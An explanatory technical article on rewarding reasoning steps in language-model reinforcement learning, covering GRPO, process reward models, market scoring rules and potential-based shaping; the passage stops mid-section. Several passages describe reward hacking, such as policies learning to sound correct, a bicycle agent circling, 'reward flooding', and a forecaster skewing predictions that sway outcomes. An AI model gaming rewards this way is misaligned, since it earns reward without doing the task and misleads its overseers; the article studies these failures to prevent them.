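# When rewarding each reasoning step for improving an estimate preserves outcome incentives

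## Rewarding the answer and rewarding the steps

Large language models owe much of their skill at mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers can score only the final answer, or they can also score each reasoning step. Step scores give the algorithm more feedback, but they also change what earns reward, and so may change what the model ends up doing. One family of step scores looks as if it might avoid that side effect by rewarding each step for how much it improves an estimate, such as the estimated chance that the final answer will be right. Rewards of this form appear in both forecasting theory and reinforcement learning theory.

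### A reasoning model as a policy

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Reasoning models write out intermediate work before giving an answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the example of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. A model might solve this problem in three steps.

1. The primes below 20 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19.
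2. The four smallest add up to 17, and the four largest add up to 60.
3. 17 + 60 = 77, so the answer is 77.

In reinforcement learning terms, the *state* is the prompt plus all the text so far (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*). The *action* is strictly the next token, though it is often easier to treat a whole step as the action. The *policy* is the language model itself, which gives the probability of each possible next step in each state. After step 1 above, it might put a probability of 0.8 on grouping the primes correctly and spread the remaining 0.2 over other continuations, some of them mistaken. The new state is the old one with the chosen step added at the end, so the only randomness comes from the model's own choices, unless the model uses tools or talks to somebody.

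The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one whole piece of reasoning. The return from a given step onward counts only the rewards that arrive at that step or later:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Lambert notes that γ is usually set to 1 in language model training, so rewards are not discounted.

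Most current methods directly raise the probability of steps that are followed by a high return. The model writes several solutions. For each step, the algorithm finds the small change to the model's parameters that would make that step more likely, multiplies it by a number measuring how well things went after the step, and applies the result. A positive number makes the step more likely in future, and a negative number makes it less likely.

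The raw return is a poor choice for that number. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, successes push the probabilities of their steps up and failures do nothing. Practitioners therefore subtract a *baseline*, an amount close to the expected return from that state, so that worse-than-expected attempts push the probabilities of their steps down. A baseline that does not depend on which step the model chose leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible next steps must sum to 1 and equal pushes on all of them cancel out on average. A well-chosen baseline makes the updates much less noisy by reducing their variance, as *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains.

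*Group-relative normalisation* gets its baseline from the model's other attempts at the same problem. It is the central device of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular algorithm that Lambert traces to a paper called DeepSeekMath. The algorithm samples a group of solutions to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each solution's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

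$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose one of four attempts at the prime problem is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful attempt gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. Many developers therefore restrict training to problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time.

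### One reward for thousands of tokens

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result. For the prime problem, a few lines of code can extract the last number from the solution, compare it with 77, and assign a reward of 1 or 0. For a programming task, the reward can depend on whether the model's code passes a set of tests. Outcome rewards are easy to compute when the answer can be checked, and they don't need a learned judge, which might be wrong. They are also common in practice. *ARCA* (2026) treats outcome rewards of this kind, with no separately trained estimator of future reward, as the setting most relevant to recent reasoning models.

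The weakness of rewarding only the final answer is that the reward is *sparse*, meaning that almost every action earns zero. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that such a reward can be hard to optimise even when it is exactly right. The problem grows with the length of the reasoning, because a single right-or-wrong verdict has to cover every token. According to Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a solution to a school-level word problem takes around 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1, an openly released reasoning model, averaged about 23,000 per problem on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

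*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines the *credit assignment* problem in the usual way, as working out which actions deserve the credit or blame for a reward. Group-relative normalisation with an outcome reward barely addresses this problem, because every token in a solution gets the same number. If an attempt lists the eight primes correctly but wrongly adds them up to 78, the correct list and the faulty addition both receive −0.58. Over many attempts these errors mostly average out, because correct lists appear more often in successful solutions than in failed ones, but this takes a lot of samples. Zhang judges the method crude but workable for single solutions of moderate length, and much less workable for agents that take dozens of turns with tools and web pages before anyone knows whether the task succeeded.

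### What a step score can mean

*Process supervision* means training or selecting a model by judging its reasoning steps as well as, or instead of, its final answer. Human annotators judged the steps in PRM800K, an early and influential dataset of step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Since people are slow and expensive, developers usually train a second model to imitate or replace them. This model, called a *process reward model* (PRM), scores each reasoning step. Its scores can be used to pick the best of several finished solutions, or they can be used in training as *step rewards*, in which case, as Zhang argues, the PRM is a method of credit assignment.

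Researchers use the term "process reward model" (PRM) for models that measure different things. Some PRMs estimate whether a step is correct. They are typically trained on labels of +1 for a correct step, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for an incorrect one, though Lambert cautions that these labels need not track whether the model is on the right path. Correctness is also hard to define after an error, because a later step can follow validly from a false one. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) addresses this by labelling only the position of the first error.

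Other PRMs estimate the chance of eventual success. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a partial solution as

$$q_t = \Pr(\text{final answer is correct} \mid \text{problem and steps } 1,\dots,t).$$

The standard way to estimate this is to stop after step *t*, have a model finish the solution many times, and count the successes. If 18 of 20 continuations reach 77, the estimate is 0.9. The estimate depends on which model finishes the solution, since a strong model can succeed from a step where a weak one would fail. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) therefore defines the success probability relative to a particular language model, and reports that the scores of leading PRMs, read as estimates of this probability, are often too high.

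Whether a step made success more likely depends on the change, $q_t - q_{t-1}$, not the level $q_t$. A useless remark near the end of a nearly finished solution has a high $q_t$, because success was already likely, but a change of about zero. The table shows how poorly a step's correctness can match the change in $q_t$. Each row is a possible first step on the prime problem, with invented probabilities for an imaginary model that starts with a 0.60 chance of reaching 77.

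| First step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the eight primes | Yes | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| Remarks that 2 is the only even prime | Yes | 0.60 | 0 |
| Adds up all whole numbers below 20 to get 190, planning to subtract the non-primes | Yes | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Lists 1 among the primes | No | 0.15 | −0.45 |
| Lists 4 and 9 in place of 13 | No | 0.85 | +0.25 |

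The sum of 190 is right, but the model now has to find and subtract eleven numbers, which gives it more chances to make a mistake than adding eight. Liu and colleagues make the more general point that a logically correct step may not have a higher probability of leading to the correct answer. The last row shows the reverse case. Neither 4 nor 9 is prime, but they add up to 13, so a model that continues without noticing the mistake will still arrive at 77.

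### Whether the best policies stay the same

Once step scores are used as training rewards, the model can engage in *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that gets an extra reward for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win the match. Similarly, if a PRM rewards steps that merely look plausible, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable, and rewarding every correct step clearly encourages needless ones.

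These are cases in which the added reward changes which behaviour is best, and that possibility can be put as an exact question. Let $R$ be the outcome reward, let $F_t$ be the step reward added at step $t$, and let $F$ be the sum of the step rewards over a whole solution of $T$ steps. Are the policies that maximise the expected value of $R + F$ the same as the policies that maximise the expected value of $R$? In symbols, does

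$$\arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} F_t\Big] \;=\; \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R]$$

hold, where π ranges over all policies?

Adding step rewards can easily change which policy has the higher expected reward. On the invented figures above, a policy that always opens with the correct list of primes has an expected outcome reward of 0.90, while one that always opens with the sum of 190 has 0.50. If a PRM scores neat formulas too highly, it might add an average of 0.30 in step rewards to the first policy and 0.80 to the second. The totals would then be 1.20 and 1.30, so the worse policy would receive more reward. Step rewards that added the same expected total to every policy would preserve the ranking, however that total was divided among the steps.

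Preserving outcome incentives means keeping the whole *set* of best policies the same. Many policies may tie for best under $R$. For example, a policy that always reaches 77 in three lines and one that always reaches it in thirty both earn 1. Step rewards that slightly favor length would remove the shorter policy from the set, even though the answers would all still be correct. This fails the strict definition, but it is a much milder failure than switching to a policy that is wrong half the time.

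How quickly training reaches a good policy is a separate question from which policies are best. Suppose four attempts at a problem all end in a wrong answer, but two of them began with a correct list of primes. The outcome reward treats all four alike, so the model learns nothing from them, while a sensible step reward would favour the two with good beginnings. This is the practical reason to use step rewards, and it may hold whether or not the best policies stay the same. Two reward schemes can also agree completely on the best policies and still produce different models, because real training stops well short of a maximum and the schemes may rank imperfect policies quite differently. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), which builds step rewards for language-model reasoning out of success probabilities, states both aims, guiding learning more effectively and leaving the goal of the task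 unchanged.

The question also takes $R$ as given, whether or not it is a good target. A checker that reads only the last number gives full reward to the solution that counts 4 and 9 as primes, and step rewards that preserve the best policies under $R$ will keep that solution among the best ways to answer. Someone who wants sound reasoning, and not just right answers, might therefore want step rewards that change which policies are best.

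## Market scoring rules: paying for each change to an estimate

Paying for improvements to an estimate requires a measure of how good an estimate was, and some obvious measures encourage exaggeration. Weather forecasters faced this problem long before language models, since a forecast of "70 per cent chance of rain" is neither right nor wrong when it rains. The usual answer is a proper scoring rule, which pays one forecaster for one estimate. In the early 2000s, the economist Robin Hanson proposed market scoring rules, which extend the idea to a series of people who each revise a shared estimate.

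### Scoring a single estimate

Suppose a question has $n$ possible answers, exactly one of which is true. A forecaster reports an estimate $r = (r_1, \dots, r_n)$, a list of probabilities that add up to 1, and receives the score $S(r, y)$ when the true answer $y$ comes to light. Let $p$ stand for what the forecaster really believes. The rule $S$ is *proper* if, whatever the belief, an honest report has at least as high an expected score as any other report:

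$$\sum_i p_i \, S(p, i) \;\ge\; \sum_i p_i \, S(r, i) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } r.$$

It is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when $r = p$, so that every misreport costs something.

The simplest candidate rewards the forecaster with the probability that the report gave to the true answer, $S(r, y) = r_y$. Take a yes-or-no question and a forecaster who believes "yes" with probability 0.7. Reporting $r$ for "yes" has an expected score of $0.7r + 0.3(1 - r) = 0.3 + 0.4r$, which rises until $r = 1$, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. The standard survey of the subject, Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), warns against this linear score despite its intuitive appeal. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* that the expected outcome reward is also linear in a model's probabilities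 when the model samples its answer from them and receives 1 for a right answer. The model therefore maximises its expected reward by putting all its probability on the most likely answer.

Two strictly proper rules dominate practice. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952, and Glenn Brier the quadratic rule in 1950:

$$S_{\log}(r, y) = b \log r_y, \qquad S_{\text{quad}}(r, y) = b\Big(2 r_y - \sum_k r_k^2\Big).$$

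The positive number $b$ sets the size of the stakes. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the report gave to the true answer. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this score, with its sign reversed, is the loss developers minimise when training a language model to predict text. The quadratic score is a rescaled version of the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared errors in a forecast, so lower Brier scores are better.

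### Why honesty maximises the logarithmic score

Set $b = 1$. A forecaster who believes $p$ but reports $r$ gives up an expected amount

$$\sum_i p_i \log p_i - \sum_i p_i \log r_i \;=\; \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{r_i} \;=\; D(p \,\|\, r).$$

The quantity $D(p \,\|\, r)$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To prove that honesty is best, it is enough to show that $D$ is positive unless $r = p$. The proof needs only the fact that $\ln x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Put $x = r_i / p_i$ and add up over the answers to which the forecaster gives some probability:

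$$-D(p \,\|\, r) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{r_i}{p_i} \;\le\; \sum_i p_i \Big(\frac{r_i}{p_i} - 1\Big) = \sum_i r_i - 1 \;\le\; 0.$$

Equality holds only if $r_i = p_i$ for each of those answers, that is, only if the report is honest. The base of the logarithm only changes the units; base 2 gives *bits*.

For the quadratic rule, the same subtraction leaves $\sum_i (p_i - r_i)^2$, the squared distance between belief and report. This is also zero only for an honest report, but the two rules penalize errors differently. If a forecaster believes 0.7, reporting 0.9 lowers the expected score by 0.22 bits under the logarithmic rule, while reporting 0.5 lowers it by only 0.12. Under the quadratic rule, either report lowers it by 0.08. The difference between the rules grows near the extremes, because the logarithmic penalty increases without limit as the probability reported for the true answer approaches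 zero.

Gneiting and Raftery show that proper rules are closely tied to convex functions. For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight-line function of the forecaster's belief. Honest reporting gives the highest expected score at every belief, so an honest forecaster's expected score is the maximum of these lines, which is a convex function. Conversely, any bounded, strictly convex function gives rise to a strictly proper rule. Convexity also means that gathering more evidence before reporting raises a forecaster's score on average. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who starts at 0.5 on a yes-or-no question and finds out the answer for certain gains one bit.

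### From one expert to many

Proper scoring rules work well for one expert, but a sponsor who consults ten experts gets ten estimates and has to combine them. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes the literature on this problem as mostly discouraging. For example, one might require a pooling formula to give the same result whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling, and whether an irrelevant variable is dropped before or after. Any formula that meets both of these modest requirements copies one expert and ignores the others.

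Betting markets don't need a formula. Traders see the current price, combine it with what they know, and buy or sell until nobody wants to move the price further. But a trade needs two willing parties. If one person knows something about an obscure event and everyone else is aware of their own ignorance, nobody will take the other side of the bet, and the price won't reflect what that person knows. This is the *thin market* problem. Even in a busy market, a rational trader should wonder why somebody else wants to accept the bet, since one side's gain is the other side's loss.

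Hanson's solution was to let people take turns using a single scoring rule. The sponsor posts an initial estimate $p_0$. Anyone may replace the current estimate $p$ with a new one, $p'$, and once the true answer $y$ is known that person receives

$$S(p', y) - S(p, y).$$

Each participant receives the score of the new estimate and pays the score of the old one. With the logarithmic rule, the payment is $b \log(p'_y / p_y)$. This is negative if the change made the estimate worse, so participants must deposit enough to cover their largest possible loss. The logarithmic rule also forbids reporting a probability of exactly zero, because the loss could then be infinite.

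A participant cannot change the previous estimate, so subtracting its score changes the size of the payment but leaves honest reporting the best strategy. Under the logarithmic rule with $b = 1$, a participant who believes $q$ and moves the estimate from $p$ to $q$ expects to earn $D(q \,\|\, p)$, which is positive whenever $q$ differs from $p$. Even a lone expert therefore has a reason to take part. The sponsor takes the losing side of the expert's bet, paying for information, so no other participant has to.

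### What the sponsor pays

Suppose $T$ reports move the estimate from $p_0$ to $p_T$. Adding up all the payments gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ S(p_t, y) - S(p_{t-1}, y) \big] = S(p_T, y) - S(p_0, y).$$

Each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so the sum *telescopes* to the final score minus the initial score. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, concludes that a thousand reports cost the sponsor no more than a single report with the same final estimate.

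The total also has a ceiling. Under the logarithmic rule it equals $b \log(p_T(y) / p_0(y))$, where $p_t(y)$ is the probability that estimate $p_t$ gives to the true answer. Since no probability exceeds 1, the sponsor pays at most $b \log(1/p_0(y))$. If the initial estimate is uniform, with probability $1/n$ on each answer, the most the sponsor can lose is

$$b \log n.$$

From a uniform start with $b = 1$, the most the sponsor can pay is 2 bits for four answers and about 10 bits for a thousand. An uneven starting estimate can raise the payment. For example, a sponsor who initially gives the true answer a probability of 0.01 may pay 6.6 bits. Under the quadratic rule as written above, the ceiling from a uniform start is $b(1 - 1/n)$, which is below $b$ for any number of answers.

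### An example in bits

In this example, a question has four possible answers, the initial estimate is uniform, and the scoring rule is logarithmic in base 2 with $b = 1$. Three people change the estimate in turn. The table shows the probability of the answer that turns out to be true.

| Participant | Probability before | Probability after | Payment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.25 | 0.50 | log₂(0.50/0.25) = 1.00 |
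| Ben | 0.50 | 0.40 | log₂(0.40/0.50) = −0.32 |
| Chloe | 0.40 | 0.80 | log₂(0.80/0.40) = 1.00 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.80 | log₂(0.80/0.25) = 1.68 |

The sponsor pays 1.68 bits out of a possible 2. A further participant could have earned the remaining 0.32 by raising the estimate from 0.80 to 1.

Ben could have been honest and still lost money. Under a proper rule, honesty maximises a person's expected payment, given their beliefs, but they can still lose if their evidence is misleading. Suppose Ana took her extra 0.25 evenly from the three other answers, leaving each at about 0.17, and Ben then shifted 0.10 from the true answer to one of those. If that answer had been right, Ben would have gained 0.68 bits. By Ben's own beliefs, the move had an expected payment of 0.05 bits.

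Moving to a worse estimate and back earns nothing. If Ana had gone on from 0.50 to 0.10 and then returned to 0.50, the two extra payments would have been −2.32 and +2.32. The payments cancel under any scoring rule, whichever answer is true, because the second move exactly reverses the first. Splitting a move into smaller ones in the same direction doesn't increase the total payment either. When someone else corrects the estimate, the participant who made it worse pays for the correction. Chloe's payment includes 0.32 bits from Ben for undoing his mistake.

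If a sponsor instead paid each person separately for how far their estimate beats the uniform one, Ana would receive 1 bit, Ben 0.68 and Chloe 1.68. The total would be 3.36, twice the total under the market scoring rule. Ben would profit even though he made the estimate worse, and anyone who repeated Chloe's estimate would collect another 1.68.

### The same scheme as a market

Raising the probability of an answer earns money if that answer is true and loses money if it is not, so each report is really a bet. This makes a market scoring rule equivalent to an *automated market maker*, a program that always stands ready to buy or sell at its current prices. The program sells shares in each answer, and each share pays 1 if that answer is true and nothing otherwise. Let $q_i$ be the number of shares sold so far in answer $i$. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets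 Via No-Regret Learning*, set out the logarithmic version, which in base 2 is

$$C(q) = b \log_2 \sum_j 2^{q_j/b}, \qquad \text{price}_i = \frac{2^{q_i/b}}{\sum_j 2^{q_j/b}}.$$

A buyer who changes the totals from $q$ to $q'$ pays $C(q') - C(q)$. The prices always add up to 1, so they can serve as the shared estimate.

Ana's move shows the equivalence. To raise the price of one answer from 0.25 to 0.50, she buys 1.585 shares for 0.585. If that answer is true, she collects 1.585, for a profit of exactly 1, as in the table. If it is false, she loses 0.585. She would lose the same amount under the scoring rule, because her move lowered each of the other answers, including the true one, from 1/4 to 1/6.

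The larger $b$ is, the less a given purchase moves the price and the more the sponsor can lose. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, call choosing $b$ more art than science. By then the logarithmic version had become the default, and Microsoft and Yahoo! were among its users. One reason to prefer it is that a conditional bet does not change the estimated chance of the condition. In Hanson's example, somebody who bets that it will rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday does not change the estimated chance of rain on Monday. Among market scoring rules, only the logarithmic ones have this property in general.

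### Who has a reason to be honest

A strictly proper rule guarantees that honest reporting maximises a participant's expected payment only if the participant acts once, cares only about this payment and cannot affect the outcome.

Acting once matters because, as Chen and Pennock note, someone who will get another turn may profit from misleading the others in the meantime. The guarantee also covers people who take many turns but treat each as their last. Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan (2012) call such participants myopic in *Designing Informative Securities* and show that they report their current beliefs every time.

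Caring only about the payment rules out risk aversion and side interests, such as owning shares whose value depends on the forecast. Leaving the estimate alone guarantees a payment of zero, so a risk-averse participant may move it only part of the way towards their real belief. Hanson mentions an old remedy, which is to pay in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. Each extra ticket then adds the same amount to the chance of winning, so a person who cares only about winning has no reason to be cautious.

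John McCarthy stated the third condition explicitly in a 1956 paper, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), but most later work assumes it without comment. Oesterheld and colleagues study what happens when it fails. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. Three forecasts would prove accurate once published: 10, 60 and 90 per cent. All three are honest, but under the logarithmic rule the 60 per cent forecast has an expected score of −0.97 bits, against −0.47 for either of the others, because an outcome close to a coin flip is hard to predict. A forecaster who maximises the score would therefore rather publish 10 or 90 per cent, and that choice would help determine whether the bank gets into trouble.

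Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, when a forecast can influence the outcome, every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes gives an inaccurate forecast a higher score than the only accurate one. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules that keep the best report close to an honest one if the forecaster's influence is limited. With three or more outcomes, no rule can do this in general. A reasoning model that estimates its own chance of reaching the right answer is in a similar position, because its later steps help determine whether the answer is right.

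An honest report can still be a poor one, because proper payments give participants a reason to draw the right inferences but not the ability to do so. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) ran 1,772 small markets with the logarithmic rule, each with three language models as traders. Each trader received some private information, and together they had enough to work out the answer. The median market probability for the right answer was 0.91, but it fell to 0.5, no better than a coin flip, on the hardest puzzles, where traders had to reason at length about what the others must know. More capable models released by April 2026 did better on the easier puzzles but not on the hardest ones.

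### Five rules with the same optimum

A model trained with a scoring rule has to learn both to find evidence and to report what the evidence supports. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a language model to search news articles and forecast the same event on several dates, and they score each forecast separately. They show that under any strictly proper rule, the model's expected shortfall from the best possible forecast is exactly the sum of two gaps, one from not finding all the available evidence and the other from not reporting what the evidence it did find implies. Training with the quadratic rule cut the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of test questions, and better searching and better reporting both contributed.

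In theory, any strictly proper rule would work, because honest reporting is the unique best policy under all of them. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether the choice matters in practice. They trained the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, five times on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, changing only the scoring rule. Each run used 200 steps, with eight attempts per question. The model received one reward, for its final probability. Because the sum telescopes, rewarding every revision from a fixed starting estimate would give the same total, up to a constant.

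They also used the spherical rule and two members of the "beta" family, in addition to the logarithmic and quadratic rules. The spherical rule divides the probability of the true answer by the length of the probability vector. The beta family lets the designer choose where errors matter most. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on probabilities near 0.5. The table gives the results on 965 questions that the models had not seen. Calibration error measures the gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The ranking score is the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that did not.

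| Training reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error | Ranking score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Quadratic | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
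| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

All five rewards improved the forecasts, but the resulting models differed in calibration and response length. Beta(8,8) removed little of the original model's calibration error, and the longest responses were about seven times as long as the shortest.

A small calculation suggests why. The training algorithm is a variant of GRPO, so its updates depend on how far apart the scores of different attempts at a question are. Suppose one attempt gives an event a 2 per cent chance, another gives it 10 per cent, and the event happens. Under the logarithmic rule, using natural logarithms, their scores differ by 1.61, compared with 0.15 for attempts at 50 and 58 per cent. The first difference is therefore about eleven times the second, whereas under the quadratic rule it is only about twice as large. As a result, the two rules direct learning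 towards different mistakes within 200 steps.

Some of the differences in the table are probably due to luck. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and quadratic runs with three random seeds each, the quadratic rule lost its small lead on the Brier score, averaging 0.1662 against 0.1651 for the logarithmic rule. The average ranking scores were identical. The difference in the make-up of the errors persisted. In a statistical decomposition of the forecasts, models trained with the quadratic rule extracted more relevant information, while those trained with the logarithmic rule had less systematic bias and less random scatter. The other three rules had only one run each, and all the runs used one model and one set of training settings, so the ranking of the five rules is much less certain than the finding that they differ.

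Gao and colleagues found a sharper contrast in small reasoning models that answered multiple-choice exam questions. Each question had a fixed correct answer, so complete certainty in that answer is optimal under the proper rules and even under the linear score, which is not proper, but the models never reached that optimum. After training on ordinary correctness rewards, they gave at least 99 per cent confidence to between 61 and 69 per cent of their wrong answers, compared with about 1 per cent or less after training with the quadratic rule. However, when one of the models had to check proposed solutions to school mathematics problems, it became overconfident under the quadratic rule, and the logarithmic rule gave better results.

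## Potential-based shaping: added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A market scoring rule penalises anyone who makes the shared estimate worse. Some early step rewards in reinforcement learning had no such penalty. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and they added a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap it collected rewards while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

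According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), this failure motivated the central theorem on added rewards. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified a form of step reward that can never make circling, or any other behavior, better than the behavior that was best without it.

### The theorem and its proof

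A *potential* Φ assigns a number to each state. The number might measure how close the bicycle is to the goal, or how promising a half-finished solution looks. *Potential-based shaping* adds the following reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here γ is the discount factor used in training. Ng and colleagues proved that adding $F$ leaves the set of best policies unchanged, a property called *policy invariance*. This holds even if the potential is very inaccurate, provided a few other conditions are met.

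The proof adds up the shaping rewards along a path through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The shaping reward adds the potential of each intermediate state when the agent enters it and subtracts it when the agent leaves, with the same discount both times, so these terms cancel. If the potential is zero at the end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. For a language model, $s_0$ is the prompt, which the model does not choose. Shaping therefore subtracts $\Phi(s_0)$ from the return of every solution to a given problem, and from the expected return of every policy on that problem.

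Potential-based shaping preserves the order of all policies and the gaps in their returns, not just which policies are best. Because the cancellation holds for each path separately, this is also true for agents that can carry out only some policies. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, use this fact for agents that have no memory and see only part of their surroundings.

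The same sum can start from any later state. Let the *action value* $Q^*(s, a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. From $s$ onwards, the shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s)$, which gives

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - \Phi(s).$$

The potential on the right depends on the state before the action, so it lowers the value of every available action equally. Klassen notes that the same identity holds for the action values of any fixed policy. In the prime-number problem, opening with the correct list gave a 0.90 chance of success and opening with the sum of 190 gave 0.50. If the prompt has a potential of 0.60 and γ is 1, the shaped values are 0.30 and −0.10, so the correct list is still better by 0.40.

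### Three states in a loop

An example shows what goes wrong without the cancellation. An agent starts in state A, moves to B and then to C. At C it can either finish, for an outcome reward of 1, or return to A. The potentials of A, B and C are 0, 0.5 and 1, the potential after finishing is 0, and γ is 0.9. An ordinary progress bonus rewards each rise in potential but doesn't penalize falls, much like the bicycle reward.

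| Move | Outcome reward | Progress bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.40 |
| C back to A | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
| C to finish | 1 | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

With the progress bonus, an agent that finishes at the first opportunity has a return of 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.81 = 1.76. The first lap of the loop adds 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and each later lap adds 0.729 times as much as the one before. Circling forever therefore has a return of 0.95 / (1 − 0.729) = 3.51, so the best policy never finishes.

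With the potential-based reward, a lap is worth 0.45 + 0.36 − 0.81 = 0, and circling forever is also worth 0. Finishing at the first opportunity is worth 0.81, the same as under the outcome reward alone, because the potential of A is zero.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, writes that no cycle yields a net benefit from shaping. This is exactly true only when γ is 1. With discounting, a cycle of $L$ steps that starts and ends in $s$ earns $(\gamma^L - 1)\Phi(s)$, which is slightly positive if the potential of $s$ is negative. For instance, lowering the three potentials in the example by 1 would make a lap from A earn +0.27. Circling forever would then earn a total of 1 in shaping rewards, but finishing would earn the same total plus the outcome reward, so the agent would still do better by finishing.

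Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested both kinds of reward on agents that had to cross small grid worlds through a gap in a wall or in a line of lava. They measured progress by straight-line distance to the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with an ordinary progress bonus learned the task, and their preferred actions led them into loops in almost every test. When the same distances were used as a potential, 17 of 20 agents learned the task.

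### What the converse rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward not of the potential form changes the best policy for some combination of transition probabilities and outcome reward. A designer who knows nothing about either can therefore rely only on potential-based rewards. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the result to designers who know certain things about the transitions.

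The converse still allows other rewards to be harmless in some environments. Suppose a developer adds a bonus of 0.10 for opening the prime problem with the sum of 190. No potential could produce this bonus, because it raises the total for one opening and not for the others. It is harmless for the imaginary model above, since 0.50 + 0.10 is still well below 0.90. But a stronger model might succeed 95 per cent of the time after the correct list and 90 per cent after the sum. For that model the bonus would make the sum the better opening, since 0.90 + 0.10 is more than 0.95.

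Added rewards that aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged have helped in some experiments and hurt in others. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward functions for grid-world tasks, without restricting it to the potential-based form. In one task, an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time without added rewards, and 97.6 per cent of the time after the language model had revised its reward function in response to trial runs. In a task with lava to avoid, the language model's first reward function lowered average success from 64 to 38 per cent, although results varied widely between runs. One recurring fault was "reward flooding", in which the agent accumulates bonuses without completing the task.

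### Conditions for the guarantee

The shaping reward must use the same discount factor as training, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, specify. If $F$ uses a different factor $\gamma_F$, the cancellation is incomplete and leaves an extra

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t (\gamma_F - \gamma)\, \Phi(s_{t+1}).$$

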